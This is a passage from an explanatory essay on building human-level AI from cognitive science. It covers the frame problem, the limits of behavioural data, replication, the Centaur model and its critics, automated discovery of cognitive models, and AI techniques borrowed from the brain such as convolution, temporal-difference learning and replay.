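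Practical projects also simplify their tasks, which is a sensible way to get them finished but leaves out difficult parts that a theory of the whole mind would have to explain, such as recognising an unmarked cup in a messy kitchen. Some builders stuck barcodes on objects so that a robot could recognise them, or had it practise grasping on plush toys because soft things are easier to hold. Most systems that understand language cover one subject and a limited range of sentences.

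### The frame problem

General reasoning is the largest gap. In 1969 McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described what they called the frame problem, which arises when a programmer uses logic to describe actions. If a robot paints a block red, the programmer has to state that the block is now red, and also that it hasn't moved, that the door is still shut and that the other blocks are the same colour as before. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, the programmer might have to write nearly 100,000 statements about what each action leaves unchanged.

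The obvious remedy is a general rule that nothing changes without a reason, but early versions of this rule failed. In a famous example, someone loads a gun, waits and then fires it, and the logic could not rule out that the gun had unloaded itself during the wait. By the 1990s logicians had found versions that work for a wide range of cases. A production system can avoid much of the difficulty by leaving each fact in working memory until a rule changes it.

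Knowing which facts matter is a harder problem, which philosophers often also call the "frame problem". Daniel Dennett imagined a robot that has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a bomb in it. The robot pulls out the wagon holding the battery, but the bomb is on the same wagon and comes too. The designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions, but the bomb goes off while it is still proving that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. They then build a third that ignores irrelevant consequences, and it sits outside the room listing the thousands of things it has decided to ignore.

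*Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Science have the Same Problem* (Cassimatis, 2006) gives the everyday example of a hill on a map. The marking means there is a hill in that place unless the mapmaker was lying, a developer has levelled the hill, or the map shows sand dunes that move. But the dunes may not have moved if they are part of a protected historical site. People recognise such exceptions almost at once, though nobody learns them all in advance.

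The philosopher Jerry Fodor turned this into a general argument in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He thought some mental processes use only a limited stock of information. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them seem different in length. They still seem different to someone who has measured them, because the visual system doesn't use that knowledge. Processes like this resemble the housefly's independent steering systems, and scientists can study them one at a time.

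Deciding what to believe is different, because anything a person knows might turn out to matter. A fact about plants could help settle a question about the stars, if someone saw the connection. The plausibility of a new belief also depends on the person's other beliefs. A lie may be the simplest explanation of a friend's story or the most far-fetched, depending on everything else the person knows about her.

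Suppose someone has 100,000 beliefs and can check one every 50 milliseconds, the time that designers of cognitive architectures allow for a single step. Checking them all would take 83 minutes. Some beliefs matter only in combination, and checking all 5 billion pairs would take about eight years. A shortcut that picked out the relevant beliefs would save time, but it would need a way to identify which beliefs are relevant, which was the original problem. Fodor concluded that the more widely a mental process draws on what a person knows, the less anybody understands it, and he doubted that theories of the mind as a computer could explain such processes.

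People may be worse at this than Fodor supposed. They often miss relevant facts, and scientists can take decades to notice a connection. People also don't seem to go through their beliefs one by one. In ACT-R, the current situation can raise the activation of facts associated with it, so the likely candidates come to mind without a search. Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars proposed in 2005 that many specialised processes work in parallel and compete for a shared workspace, which would remove the need for a central process that examines everything. These ideas are reasonable, but they mostly shift the problem to explaining why the mapmaker's dishonesty comes to mind when it matters and not when it doesn't.

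Large language models are now evidence against the stronger reading of Fodor. They run on ordinary computers and can discuss Cassimatis's map, including the exceptions, so machines can apparently judge relevance well in many cases. This doesn't much help someone taking the psychological route, because nobody wrote down how to do it. The models learned a method in training, and it is hard to extract from their billions of parameters.

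### Different theories, same behaviour

Collecting more behavioural data can only go so far in helping psychologists choose between theories. John Anderson, whose group built ACT-R, demonstrated this limit in 1978 during a dispute about mental images. Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler had shown people drawings of two objects at different angles and asked whether the objects were the same. The time people took rose steadily with the difference in angle, by about a second for every 50 or 60 degrees, as if they were turning a picture in their heads. Others thought the mind stores descriptions, such as lists of parts and positions, rather than pictures. Newell told Shepard and Lynn Cooper, who had found similar effects, that their data were extraordinarily impressive, but he also doubted that any continuous physical rotation was going on.

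Anderson's argument was that an experiment never tests a representation alone. It tests a representation together with the processes that use it, and a change in one can make up for a change in the other. Suppose theory A has mental pictures and a process *P* that turns one picture into the next. Let *f* be a translation that gives each picture its own description, so that no two pictures share one. Theory B can then have descriptions and the process

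*P*′ = *f* ∘ *P* ∘ *f*⁻¹,

which means: translate the description back into a picture, do what theory A does, and translate the result into a description again. If B also translates when it takes in the drawing and when it gives an answer, the two theories always give the same answers. B can match A's times too, for example by changing the listed positions in small steps, each of which takes as long as a small turn of the picture.

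Critics such as Zenon Pylyshyn replied that B is A in disguise, and that a mind which constantly translated back and forth would be absurdly inefficient. This objection is fair if the formula is taken literally. Anderson denied that behaviour alone could settle the question, but he allowed that scientists can prefer the simpler or more efficient theory, and that evidence from the brain could decide the matter. His group later compared ACT-R with brain scans. *Questioning Foundations*, a chapter of the textbook *What Is Cognitive Psychology?*, likewise connects the field's many debates with methods that let psychologists propose many competing theories.

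If two designs behave identically in every situation, a builder can use whichever is easier to program. But experiments cover only a few situations. Two theories may agree on every rotation task anyone has tried and still lead to machines that behave completely differently when they have to pack a suitcase. A human-level machine must handle new tasks, and the builder can't tell from the data which theory will carry over to them.

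### What the field rewards

Cassimatis thinks researchers could do more about these gaps if their fields gave them a reason to. In his view, someone can do first-rate work by the standards of cognitive science without getting closer to explaining human-level intelligence. A linguist can predict which sentences people accept without asking how anyone understands a sentence in a second or two, and a neuroscientist can identify which brain region is active during a task without learning what that region does.

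Cassimatis mainly criticizes what he calls the model fit imperative, the demand that a model match people's reaction times and error rates. Like Hayes and Ford, he draws on the history of flight. If the Wright brothers had been required to match data on how fast birds flap their wings, they might have spent decades on flapping before they got back to flight. Matching reaction times is a good way to choose between several programs that can all do algebra. But no program had human-level intelligence, so Cassimatis thought researchers should first find one that did and consider its reaction times afterwards. He wanted a separate field for this work, with its own funding and tests.

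Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson make a related complaint in *What Should AGI Learn From AI & CogSci?* They argue that a finding about people helps an AI builder only if it comes with a reason why any intelligent system should work that way. Otherwise the builder can't tell a useful mechanism from an accident of human biology. For example, if people can keep only about four things in mind at once, that limit might help them stay focused, or it might just result from a shortage of suitable neurons. A builder should copy the limit only if it helps with focus.

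Cassimatis was right about the incentives, but researchers have since built the kind of program he asked for without finding the explanation he expected. His example of a great advance was a system that could talk about someone's schedule as well as a human assistant. He thought its designers would have to discover how to combine sound, grammar, meaning and social knowledge within a fraction of a second, and that their ideas would greatly help cognitive science. Language models can now hold such conversations, but their designers didn't have to make that discovery because the models acquired the ability through training.

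### Do the findings hold up?

Newell assumed that the phenomena on his list were real. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of about 270 researchers, reported the results of repeating 100 psychology studies published in 2008. Almost all the original studies had reported a statistically significant result, but only 36% of the repeats did, and the effects were on average half as large. In cognitive psychology 50% of the repeats were significant, compared with 25% in social psychology. Critics objected that some of the repeats differed from the originals in ways that mattered. SCORE, a newer and larger programme, repeated findings from more than 150 papers across the social and behavioural sciences, and about half held up.

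An AI design that depends on many findings can easily include a false one, even if most are sound. If a design depends on ten independent findings and each has a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is 0.1%. At 90% each, it is still only 35%.

These rates are for recent papers, but architectures rely mostly on older results that many laboratories have repeated. In 2018 Rolf Zwaan and colleagues repeated nine well-known experiments in cognitive psychology, on topics such as memory for lists and responses to distracting signals. All nine effects appeared again, even in people who had taken part before. Unreliable findings are a serious problem for psychology in general, but they don't explain why Soar lacks common sense.

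Many psychologists now think weak theory does more damage than unreliable data. Paul Meehl complained in the 1960s that a typical theory predicts only that one group will score higher than another. Two groups are almost never exactly equal, so with enough people in the study such a prediction has a 50% chance of success even if the theory is worthless. The ACT-R equation for recall is easier to refute, because it predicts how much recall slows as the delay grows. In 2019 Klaus Oberauer and Stephan Lewandowsky argued that many psychological theories are too loosely connected to their predictions for a failed experiment to count against them, and that repeating experiments more carefully will not fix this.

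Iris van Rooij, who led the attempt to prove that machines can't learn human behaviour, also wrote a paper with Giosuè Baggio in 2021. They argued that psychologists put too much effort into studying effects, such as people being slower in one condition than another, and too little into studying capacities, such as understanding a sentence. Newell made nearly the same complaint in 1973.

### Why reliable facts do not make a design

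Some findings are well established, and memory decay is probably the best example. Around 1880 Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of meaningless syllables and measured how much effort he saved when he learned them again. He saved 58% after 20 minutes, 34% after a day and 21% after a month. Jaap Murre and Joeri Dros repeated the study in 2015, with one person who spent 70 hours on the lists, and got a similar curve.

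Memory decay even has the kind of justification that Wang and colleagues ask for. In 1991 Anderson and Lael Schooler counted words in newspaper headlines and found that the longer a word had been absent, the less likely it was to appear the next day. This likelihood fell along much the same kind of curve as human memory. Forgetting may therefore be a good way to keep the most useful facts easy to recall, and an engineer could use the same curve to decide which files a computer should keep quick to access.

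Psychologists also know a lot about the limits of attention. When two signals come in quick succession and each needs a response, the second response is late, often by a few tenths of a second. Practice makes people faster, by a lot at first and then by less and less. The exact shape of this learning curve is less certain than textbooks long suggested. Researchers used to describe it as a power law, but in 2000 Andrew Heathcote and colleagues reanalysed 40 data sets and found that an exponential curve usually fits individual people better. The power law seems to come partly from averaging over people, which Newell had warned against.

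These facts are not enough to produce a design. For example, when a shopper checks a bill against what she remembers buying, the memory equation gives the chance that she recalls the eggs. It doesn't specify how her memory represents eggs, why she thinks of comparing the price with the one on the shelf, or what she does when she is sure she bought six and the bill has twelve. From what is known about attention, we can predict that she will slow down if the cashier talks to her. From the practice curve, we can predict how much faster she will be next year, but not what she will have learned.

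Each of these laws relates one measurement to another. They are useful for checking a finished design, as braking distance and fuel use are for a car, but many different designs would satisfy them. A builder also needs to know what each part contains and in what form it passes its results to the others. Cassimatis calls a large part of this the integration problem. The best models of logical reasoning, probabilistic reasoning and memory use such different methods that nobody knows how to combine them, although people combine these abilities without noticing.

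The claim that no theory covers all of cognition is therefore right, and it would still be right if every experiment in psychology replicated.

### Does building require a theory?

The claim that a builder needs the theory first is much weaker. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712. Sadi Carnot published the first real theory of how much work such engines could do in 1824, and physicists completed thermodynamics in the 1850s, partly to understand machines that had been pumping water for more than a century.

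Newcomen did have some theory to rely on. It had been discovered that air has weight, and in his engine air pressure pushed the piston into a cylinder where steam had just condensed. This was a small part of what physicists later knew, but it was the part he needed. His engine also gave him clear results, since anyone could see whether it raised water.

A builder of minds can work in the same way up to a point. Builders can see what is missing when a program performs a task, which is how Laird's group found that Rosie can't form new abstract concepts alone. Newell thought psychologists would find a unified theory only by building complete models, and Cassimatis thought much the same. If they are right, waiting for the theory is bad advice even on this route, because building is one way to get it.

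A builder who writes every process by hand has to know or guess each one. Trial and error worked for Newcomen, who had one cylinder to get right, but it is slow when each correction means another rule. TacAir-Soar's thousands of rules cover only one profession.

A partial theory is much more useful when a machine can learn the rest. Bayesian program learning started from a theory of pen strokes, and convolutional networks started from even less. Neither required a complete theory of vision. Researchers can also apply learning to the theory itself by fitting a network to records of what people do in experiments, as they did with the model Centaur.

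So the argument should be limited to attempts to write a complete human mind by hand, which need a complete theory that nobody has and that there is no good reason to expect soon. Using psychology to give a learning system a better start takes only a few good ideas, and psychology already has some.

The other routes depend much less on the missing theory. Brute force needs a way to score the result, and language models have learned to converse without anyone knowing how people do it. A brain-inspired hybrid needs an account of only the mechanisms its builders choose to copy, although neuroscience has large gaps too. On copying a whole brain, *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (Cannon, 2011) pointed out that people can scan and simulate systems they don't understand. Allen and Greaves argued that a scan shows where the parts are, but a simulation also has to reproduce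 how each part behaves. They compared simulating a brain from a scan alone to simulating a bird's flight from a diagram of its anatomy, in a passage covered by Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*. But knowing how each kind of neuron behaves is still much less than knowing how a person thinks.

The lack of a theory also limits brute force somewhat, because brute force works least well where nobody can define a good result. A psychologist who could explain what makes one research plan or piece of advice better than another would be much of the way to writing a program that scores them. Developers could then use those scores for training without waiting for the rest of the theory.

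## Models of human behaviour learned from data

A machine might be able to learn how people think from records of what they do, if psychologists can't write it down themselves. Many published experiments include every choice each volunteer made. Researchers now use these records to train large neural networks that predict the next choice and to search automatically for short models a person can read.

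### How Centaur works

The best-known network is Centaur. The psychologist Marcel Binz and his colleagues built it from Llama 3.1, a 70-billion-parameter language model that Meta lets anyone download and modify. Zimmer (2025) reports in The New York Times that Llama's humanlike range made them wonder whether they could train it to behave like a human mind.

For *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) chose 160 experiments with public data and wrote them out as text. Each transcript covers one person's whole session. It gives the instructions and then describes every trial, for example which shape appeared, which key the person pressed and which key was correct. The collection, called Psych-101, contains 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. Most of the experiments study learning and decision-making, for example by having people choose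 repeatedly between two slot machines.

Binz and colleagues then trained Llama to predict the next token in these transcripts, but counted the loss only on the tokens that recorded people's choices. They left Llama's own parameters alone and added a small set of new ones. If **W** is the grid of numbers in one layer, the layer now uses

**W** + α**L**₁**L**₂,

where α is a constant and **L**₁ and **L**₂ are long, thin grids only eight numbers wide. For a layer with 8,000 inputs and 8,000 outputs, this means training 128,000 new numbers and leaving 64 million old ones as they were. The new parameters came to 0.15% of the total, and training them took about five days on a single GPU.

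### How well it predicts

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. Before each choice, Centaur received the whole session so far, including the person's earlier choices, and gave a probability for each possible response. The researchers compared it with the original Llama and with 14 models designed by hand for particular kinds of task.

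They also tried experiments not included in Psych-101. One replaced the spaceships in a familiar treasure-hunting game with magic carpets. Another added a third option to a game that had two in the training data. A third used logic questions based on the American law school admission test (LSAT), although Psych-101 contained no logical reasoning. The table shows the typical probability that each model gave to the choice a person actually made, calculated from the published losses.

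| Test | Centaur | Llama | Hand-made models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| New cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Third option | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | None available |

Centaur predicted new people's behaviour better than the hand-made model in all but one of the experiments that had such a model. The size of its lead calls for some caution. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that psychologists usually fit a hand-made model to each person separately, whereas here each model used one set of numbers for everybody. In the game with a third option, the hand-made model used numbers fitted to the two-option version. The result on logic is also less impressive than it looks. LSAT questions normally have five possible answers, so if these did too, giving every answer the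 same probability would have scored 20%.

Centaur did predict measurements it had never been trained on. People tend to respond more slowly when they are less sure what to choose, and Centaur's uncertainty about a choice predicted how long people took better than Llama's did. Its internal activity also predicted brain scans of 94 people playing the treasure-hunting game better than Llama's did.

### What the critics found

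The paper claims that Centaur can simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressed in words. Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues tested this by giving it simple tasks outside its training data. According to Science's *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly remember about seven. It could also be prompted to give reaction times of one millisecond, far faster than any person can respond. Facts in an ACT-R model's memory fade, so it could not easily recall that many digits, but nothing in Centaur limits its memory in this way.

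Other critics suspected that Centaur predicted choices without using information about the task. People's choices follow patterns, such as repeating the last response, and a model that learns these patterns can predict choices well without information about the experiment. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur could still beat the hand-made models after they removed the task description.

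Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks on which Centaur had done best and replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J. A model that followed this order would have predicted people's choices badly, but Centaur still predicted them better than the hand-made models on all four tasks. When Liu and Ding deleted everything except the choices themselves, Centaur still did better than the hand-made models on two tasks. However, it did best with the original text, so it was making some use of what they had removed.

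In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) repeated this kind of test on 27 experiments, using eight smaller models they had trained on Psych-101. Removing the instructions reduced the models' advantage over guessing by only 16%. Replacing what people saw and the feedback they got with vague phrases such as "a shape" eliminated that advantage and left the models slightly worse than guessing. They did even worse when given only a minimal instruction and the past choices. The shortcut therefore seems to work on some tasks but not on most.

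The odd wording may explain part of the collapse, because the models had never trained on transcripts with the details blanked out. But Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials. This made little difference in a task where the trials were independent, and a large difference in one where each question depended on the previous answer. A model whose predictions didn't depend on the task would be unlikely to show both results.

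Predicting the next choice is also much easier than behaving like a person from start to finish. Suppose a player chooses the left-hand slot machine 55 times, notices that it has stopped paying, and then chooses the right-hand one 45 times. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first, but a simulated player that follows this rule never switches machines.

Namazova and colleagues therefore let Centaur play by itself, feeding its own choices back to it. In a game where the better machine changed halfway through, some simulated players never switched and others seemed to choose at random. The original Llama predicted choices less well but switched in a more lifelike way. This test compared the models with choices generated by a standard learning model, not with people, so it is weaker evidence than their other two tests. In one of those, players sorted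 cards by a hidden rule that changed without warning, and Centaur stuck to old rules and abandoned correct ones much more often than people do.

The two groups disagreed about the remaining test, the horizon task, in which people choose between two slot machines and explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur, playing alone, won about as many points as people and explored in a similar way. Namazova and colleagues found that it didn't reproduce the effect of having more choices left. The groups measured exploration differently, which may explain some of the conflict. Even so, researchers shouldn't substitute Centaur for volunteers without checking that it reproduces the particular effect they care about.

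Binz's team has given only a partial answer to research suggesting that Centaur had mostly memorised patterns. The team had not replied to Live Science's questions about that research when the magazine published its article, but the original paper includes a relevant test. In an earlier study, volunteers could predict other people's moves in simple economic games but not those of an artificial player with matching statistics. Centaur showed the same difference, with 64% accuracy for people and 35% for the artificial player. A model that relied only on general statistics should have predicted both about equally well.

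The team has also built a larger collection, Psych-201, which is 3.5 times the size of Psych-101. Oh and Gobet used 18 of its experiments to test their models on unfamiliar tasks. On Psych-101, a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match Centaur, which has more than a hundred times as many. On the new experiments, larger models were clearly better, and only three of the 14 models that Oh and Gobet had trained on psychology beat the best model without such training. Training on human choices evidently teaches a model much more about the experiments in the collection than about people in general.

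### Prediction and explanation

*Centaur: A model without a theory* (Bowers and colleagues, 2025) concludes that successfully predicting behaviour doesn't imply successfully explaining it, which would be true even if Centaur's predictions were perfect. Bowers compares Centaur to a digital clock, which can show the same time as an analogue one although the two work differently. In Marr's terms, two systems can solve the same problem by different procedures, and John Anderson argued in 1978 that behaviour alone may not reveal which procedure a person uses.

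*Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) argues that a theory of the mind has to rule some things out. No serious theory allows memories to become easier to recall the longer they go unused, or allows people to remember long lists better than short ones. Invented data with these patterns would be hard to reproduce in Soar or ACT-R, but Centaur's training method could learn them easily. Centaur's success on real data therefore provides little evidence about why human memory works the way it does.

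Several of the critics built or work on ACT-R and similar architectures, so they have an interest in the outcome, but their argument still holds. Binz and colleagues partly accept it. Orr and colleagues note that an early draft called Centaur the first true unified model of human cognition, and that the published version softened this claim. The published version describes turning the model into a theory as the next step.

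A network could still help explain human behaviour if researchers experimented on it. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing many versions of a model that differ in one respect, such as design or training data. If only the versions with a certain feature reproduce a human effect, the feature may be necessary for it. A single model that matches people shows only that such a system can produce the behaviour.

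Prediction also has a more immediate use in judging how complete a theory is. People are inconsistent, so no theory can predict every choice, and psychologists usually don't know whether a theory has failed or has already captured everything predictable. A network trained on enough data gives an estimate of how much is predictable. Oh and Gobet think this is the proper role for models like Centaur, at least on the kinds of experiment the models were trained on. They cite a 2021 study in which a network trained on about 13,000 gambling problems found regularities that all 21 existing theories had missed.

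### Searching for models people can read

A readable model is usually a few lines of mathematics. One that psychologists often use for slot-machine games keeps an estimated value *V* for each machine and, after a reward *r*, changes it to

*V* + α(*r* − *V*).

If a machine's value is 0.5, the learning rate α is 0.5 and the player wins 1, the new value is 0.75. A second formula turns the values into the probabilities of choosing each machine. With typical settings, the player chooses a machine valued at 0.75 over one valued at 0.5 about 65% of the time. Researchers have designed many variations by hand, such as models in which a machine's value fades when the player doesn't choose it.

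A program can now search for such variations. FunSearch, Google DeepMind's forerunner of AlphaEvolve, likewise uses a language model to write new programs based on the better ones so far. *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (2026) explains that the original FunSearch could not include adjustable numbers like α, and credits Castro and colleagues (2025) with the idea behind an extension that can. The extension fits each new program's numbers to the recorded choices and scores the program by how probable it makes those choices.

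Castro and colleagues applied their version to slot-machine games played by people, rats and fruit flies. In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, they report that the resulting programs predicted each species' behaviour better than the best hand-made models. Another system, GeCCo, has a language model write cognitive models as code without first training it on human choices. Oh and Gobet report that GeCCo's models matched or beat both Centaur and the best hand-made models. By November 2026, researchers were also applying the approach to reasoning, in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026).

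Binz and colleagues give a small example that is easy to follow. People had to choose between two products, each with a good or bad rating from four experts, some of whom were more reliable than others. The original study had considered three strategies:

- count the good ratings;
- go by the most reliable expert who rates the products differently;
- add up the ratings, giving the four experts weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6.

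Binz and colleagues gave the transcripts to DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons before it answers, and prompted it to explain people's choices. It generated a possible explanation: people count the good ratings and, if there is a tie, go by the most reliable expert. This strategy fitted the choices better than any of the three original strategies. It scored 181.7 on the Akaike information criterion, which measures how badly a model fits and adds a penalty for each adjustable number. Lower scores are better, and Centaur scored 72.5.

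They then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the new model didn't. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. So they replaced the strict order of the two rules with a weighted average. Suppose only the best of four experts likes product A, and only the two least reliable like product B. Under the counting rule, B leads 2 to 1. The reliability rule weights the experts 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so A leads 1 to 0.375. Someone who puts 70% of the weight on the reliability rule scores A at 1 and B at about 0.86, and slightly prefers A. This model can be written in one line and scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur.

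Binz and colleagues take the result as evidence that people combine simple rules rather than add up weighted ratings, but the arithmetic doesn't quite support this. If the two scores are averaged, the 70% mixture is the same as adding up the four experts' ratings with weights of 1, 0.65, 0.475 and about 0.39, which are steeper than the weights the original study had tried. The choices alone can't show whether people apply two rules or trust the lower-ranked experts much less. Researchers can see this ambiguity because the model is readable, which is an advantage over Centaur, but they would need other evidence to resolve it, such as which ratings people look at and in what order.

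### What a builder can use

Tom Griffiths, a co-author of the Centaur paper, surveys the mathematics of the mind in *The Laws of Thought* (2026). He describes three main traditions: rules and symbols, neural networks, and probability. All three now supply working tools, such as production rules, language models and Bayes' rule. The new methods for discovering models combine them, because a neural network proposes a program and the computer scores it by probability. But the three kinds of mathematics do not by themselves provide a theory of what a particular mind does with them.

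Automated search helps the cognitive-psychology route mainly by letting researchers test many more models. Newell complained that psychologists tested one either-or question at a time, and a program can now test thousands of complete models on the same data. Each model is also ready to run, so a builder could put the rule for comparing products straight into a shopping assistant. But the rule covers only two products and four ratings, and it doesn't explain how someone decides which experts to consult or whether to buy anything.

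The search will be hard to extend to such questions because, like AlphaEvolve, it needs a score. When someone spends a month planning a new business, there is no short list of possible responses to predict, and no two people face the same situation. Binz and colleagues also had to leave out experiments they couldn't express in words, which excludes much of what people do with their eyes and hands.

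Another gap in Psych-101 and Psych-201, which Oh and Gobet point out, is that no individual appears in more than one experiment. The data can show how some people remember lists and how others weigh risks, but not how one person uses memory and judgement together. People building models this way most need to know how those abilities combine. To find out, they would have to follow the same people through many different tasks, not just recruit more volunteers.

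## How brain-inspired hybrids work

The brain constantly combines perception, memory and judgement, so builders who can't work out how people do this from their behaviour could study the brain itself. Builders of hybrids copy selected brain mechanisms as algorithms and join them to engineered parts.

*Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which Hassabis wrote with three colleagues while running DeepMind, gives two reasons for drawing on the brain. Studying the brain can suggest new algorithms, and it can provide evidence in favor of existing ones. If neuroscientists find that the brain uses an algorithm engineers have already developed, that is a reason to think a general intelligence could use it, and to persist with it when early results are poor. Hassabis and his colleagues treated biological realism as a guide rather than a requirement.

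### Vision and convolution

Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats. Some neurons, which they called simple cells, responded to an edge or bar at one angle in one place. Others, which they called complex cells, also responded to one angle, but anywhere within a small area. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that each complex cell receives signals from several simple cells that respond to the same angle.

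In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built this arrangement into a network called the neocognitron. One layer checks for a small pattern at every position, which is convolution, and the next detects whether the pattern appeared anywhere nearby, which is now called pooling. For example, if a row of six pixels is 0 0 0 1 1 1, a filter that subtracts each pixel from the one to its right gives 0 0 1 0 0, where the 1 marks the edge. A pooling unit that takes the highest of these five numbers gives 1 no matter where the edge is in the row.

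Using the same filter across the whole image means the network has far fewer numbers to learn. Connecting each pixel of a 100 × 100 image to each of 10,000 units takes 100 million adjustable numbers, while a 3 × 3 filter has nine. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a network of this kind to read handwritten postcodes. In 2012 a much larger one, AlexNet, won a photo-labelling contest with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up.

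Convolutional networks take their arrangement of layers from the cat's cortex, but engineers devised the training method and the exact sharing of filters, which a brain can't do because each neuron has its own synapses. Engineers have also been able to drop most of the structure since 2020, when transformers with little built-in knowledge of images began to match convolutional networks if they had enough pictures to learn from. Borrowing from the brain mainly saved data and computation while both were scarce, much as one would expect from Sutton's bitter lesson.

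### Dopamine and temporal-difference learning

Hassabis's second reason fits dopamine better than the first, because the algorithm came before the discovery. Sutton and Andrew Barto developed temporal-difference learning in the 1980s, drawing partly on psychologists' theories of how animals come to expect rewards. The learner keeps a value *V*(*s*) for each situation *s*, which estimates the reward still to come. When it moves on to the next situation *s*′ and receives a reward *r*, it changes the old value:

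*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + α[*r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)].

The prediction error, in square brackets, compares what the learner now expects with what it expected a moment ago. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and γ makes distant rewards count for less.

Suppose an animal sees a light, then hears a tone, and then gets juice worth 1. The values of the light and the tone both start at zero, α is 0.5 and γ is 1.

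| Trial | Error after the light | New value of the light | Error after the tone | New value of the tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

On the first trial, only the tone gains value. On the second, the light gains some because it leads to a tone that now has value. After many trials both values are close to 1, and the juice causes no error because the learner expects it. If the learner can't predict when the light will come on, the error now occurs at the light. If the juice then fails to arrive, the error is 0 − 1 = −1.

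Wolfram Schultz saw the same pattern in monkeys in the 1990s. Neurons that release dopamine fired in a burst when juice came unexpectedly. After training, they fired at the signal instead of the juice, and when no juice came, their firing dropped below its usual rate. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that these neurons broadcast the prediction error. By then Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon, a program trained with temporal-difference learning, was playing backgammon nearly as well as the best human players.

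In 2017 DeepMind researchers improved their game-playing agents by having them learn the whole range of possible rewards instead of the average. Three years later, Will Dabney and colleagues applied this idea to the brain and reported that dopamine neurons in mice differ in how optimistic their predictions seem to be, as they would if the brain used a similar algorithm. Some neuroscientists dispute the basic account of dopamine, including Huijeong Jeong and colleagues, who argued in 2022 that dopamine fits better with an algorithm that works backwards from a reward to its likely causes. Engineers can use the older algorithm whoever is right, because it works on computers.

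### Replay

In 1994 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton recorded neurons in the rat hippocampus, a part of the brain essential for forming new memories. Neurons that had fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together again when it slept, as if the brain were replaying the day's experiences. Long-Ji Lin had already published a similar method for robots, called experience replay, in 1992, so engineers did not simply borrow this idea from biology either.

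Replay became important in AI through DeepMind's DQN, a network that learned 49 Atari games from screen pixels. It saved each step of play as a record of the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation, and kept the latest million records. It trained on 32 of them at a time, drawn at random. Without random sampling, a network trains on a long run of nearly identical frames, and what it learns from them overwrites what it learned in other parts of the game.

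Few ideas borrowed from the brain have been tested as clearly as replay. Mnih and colleagues, who described DQN in 2015, also tested it without replay. Its score at Breakout, a game of knocking down bricks with a ball, fell from 317 to 10. With replay, DQN reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score in 29 of the 49 games.

### Fast and slow memory

The same overwriting happens between tasks. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a network to add 1 to other numbers and then to add 2, and found that learning the second set of sums destroyed its knowledge of the first. Both sets depend on the same connections, so changing those connections for one task damages performance on the other.

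People seldom forget like this. In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly explained the difference with two memory systems. The hippocampus stores single events quickly and keeps them apart. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, learns slowly and picks up what many events have in common. During sleep, the hippocampus replays memories and the neocortex learns from them a little at a time, with old and new memories mixed. The case of Henry Molaison fits this account. After losing most of both hippocampi in an operation in 1953, he could hardly form new memories of events but kept many from years before.

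DQN's store of records works like the fast system in a crude way. Another DeepMind method, elastic weight consolidation, borrows from evidence that the brain protects some synapses from change after learning. After task A, the method estimates how important each parameter is, *F*ᵢ. While training on task B, it minimises

*L*_B(θ) + ½λ Σ *F*ᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

where *L*_B is the error on task B, θᵢ* is the value a parameter had after task A, and λ sets how strongly to protect the old task. Suppose a parameter was 0 after task A, its error on task B alone is ½(θ − 1)², and λ is 1. The best compromise is 1/(1 + *F*). A parameter with an importance of 9 moves only to 0.1, while one with an importance of 0.1 moves to 0.91.

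In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues used the method to teach one network ten Atari games in turn. The network retained much more than one trained in the ordinary way, but it played worse than ten separate networks. Protecting important parameters also leaves less capacity for new tasks, since a network that has learned enough tasks has few unimportant parameters left.

Borrowing from the brain could help most today with continual learning, which current language models still lack. McClelland's theory describes what the two systems do, but not how the brain decides which events are worth replaying or how it fits a new fact into a network of old ones. An engineer has to solve both problems.

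### Designs for a whole mind

A few groups have tried to combine many mechanisms borrowed from the brain. Chris Eliasmith's group at the University of Waterloo published one such model, Spaun, in 2012. It has 2.5 million simulated spiking neurons, one eye that receives small images, and an arm that writes its answers. It can perform eight tasks without any change to the model between them, including recognising digits, copying a person's handwriting, memorising lists, counting, answering questions about a list, choosing between gambles and completing simple patterns.

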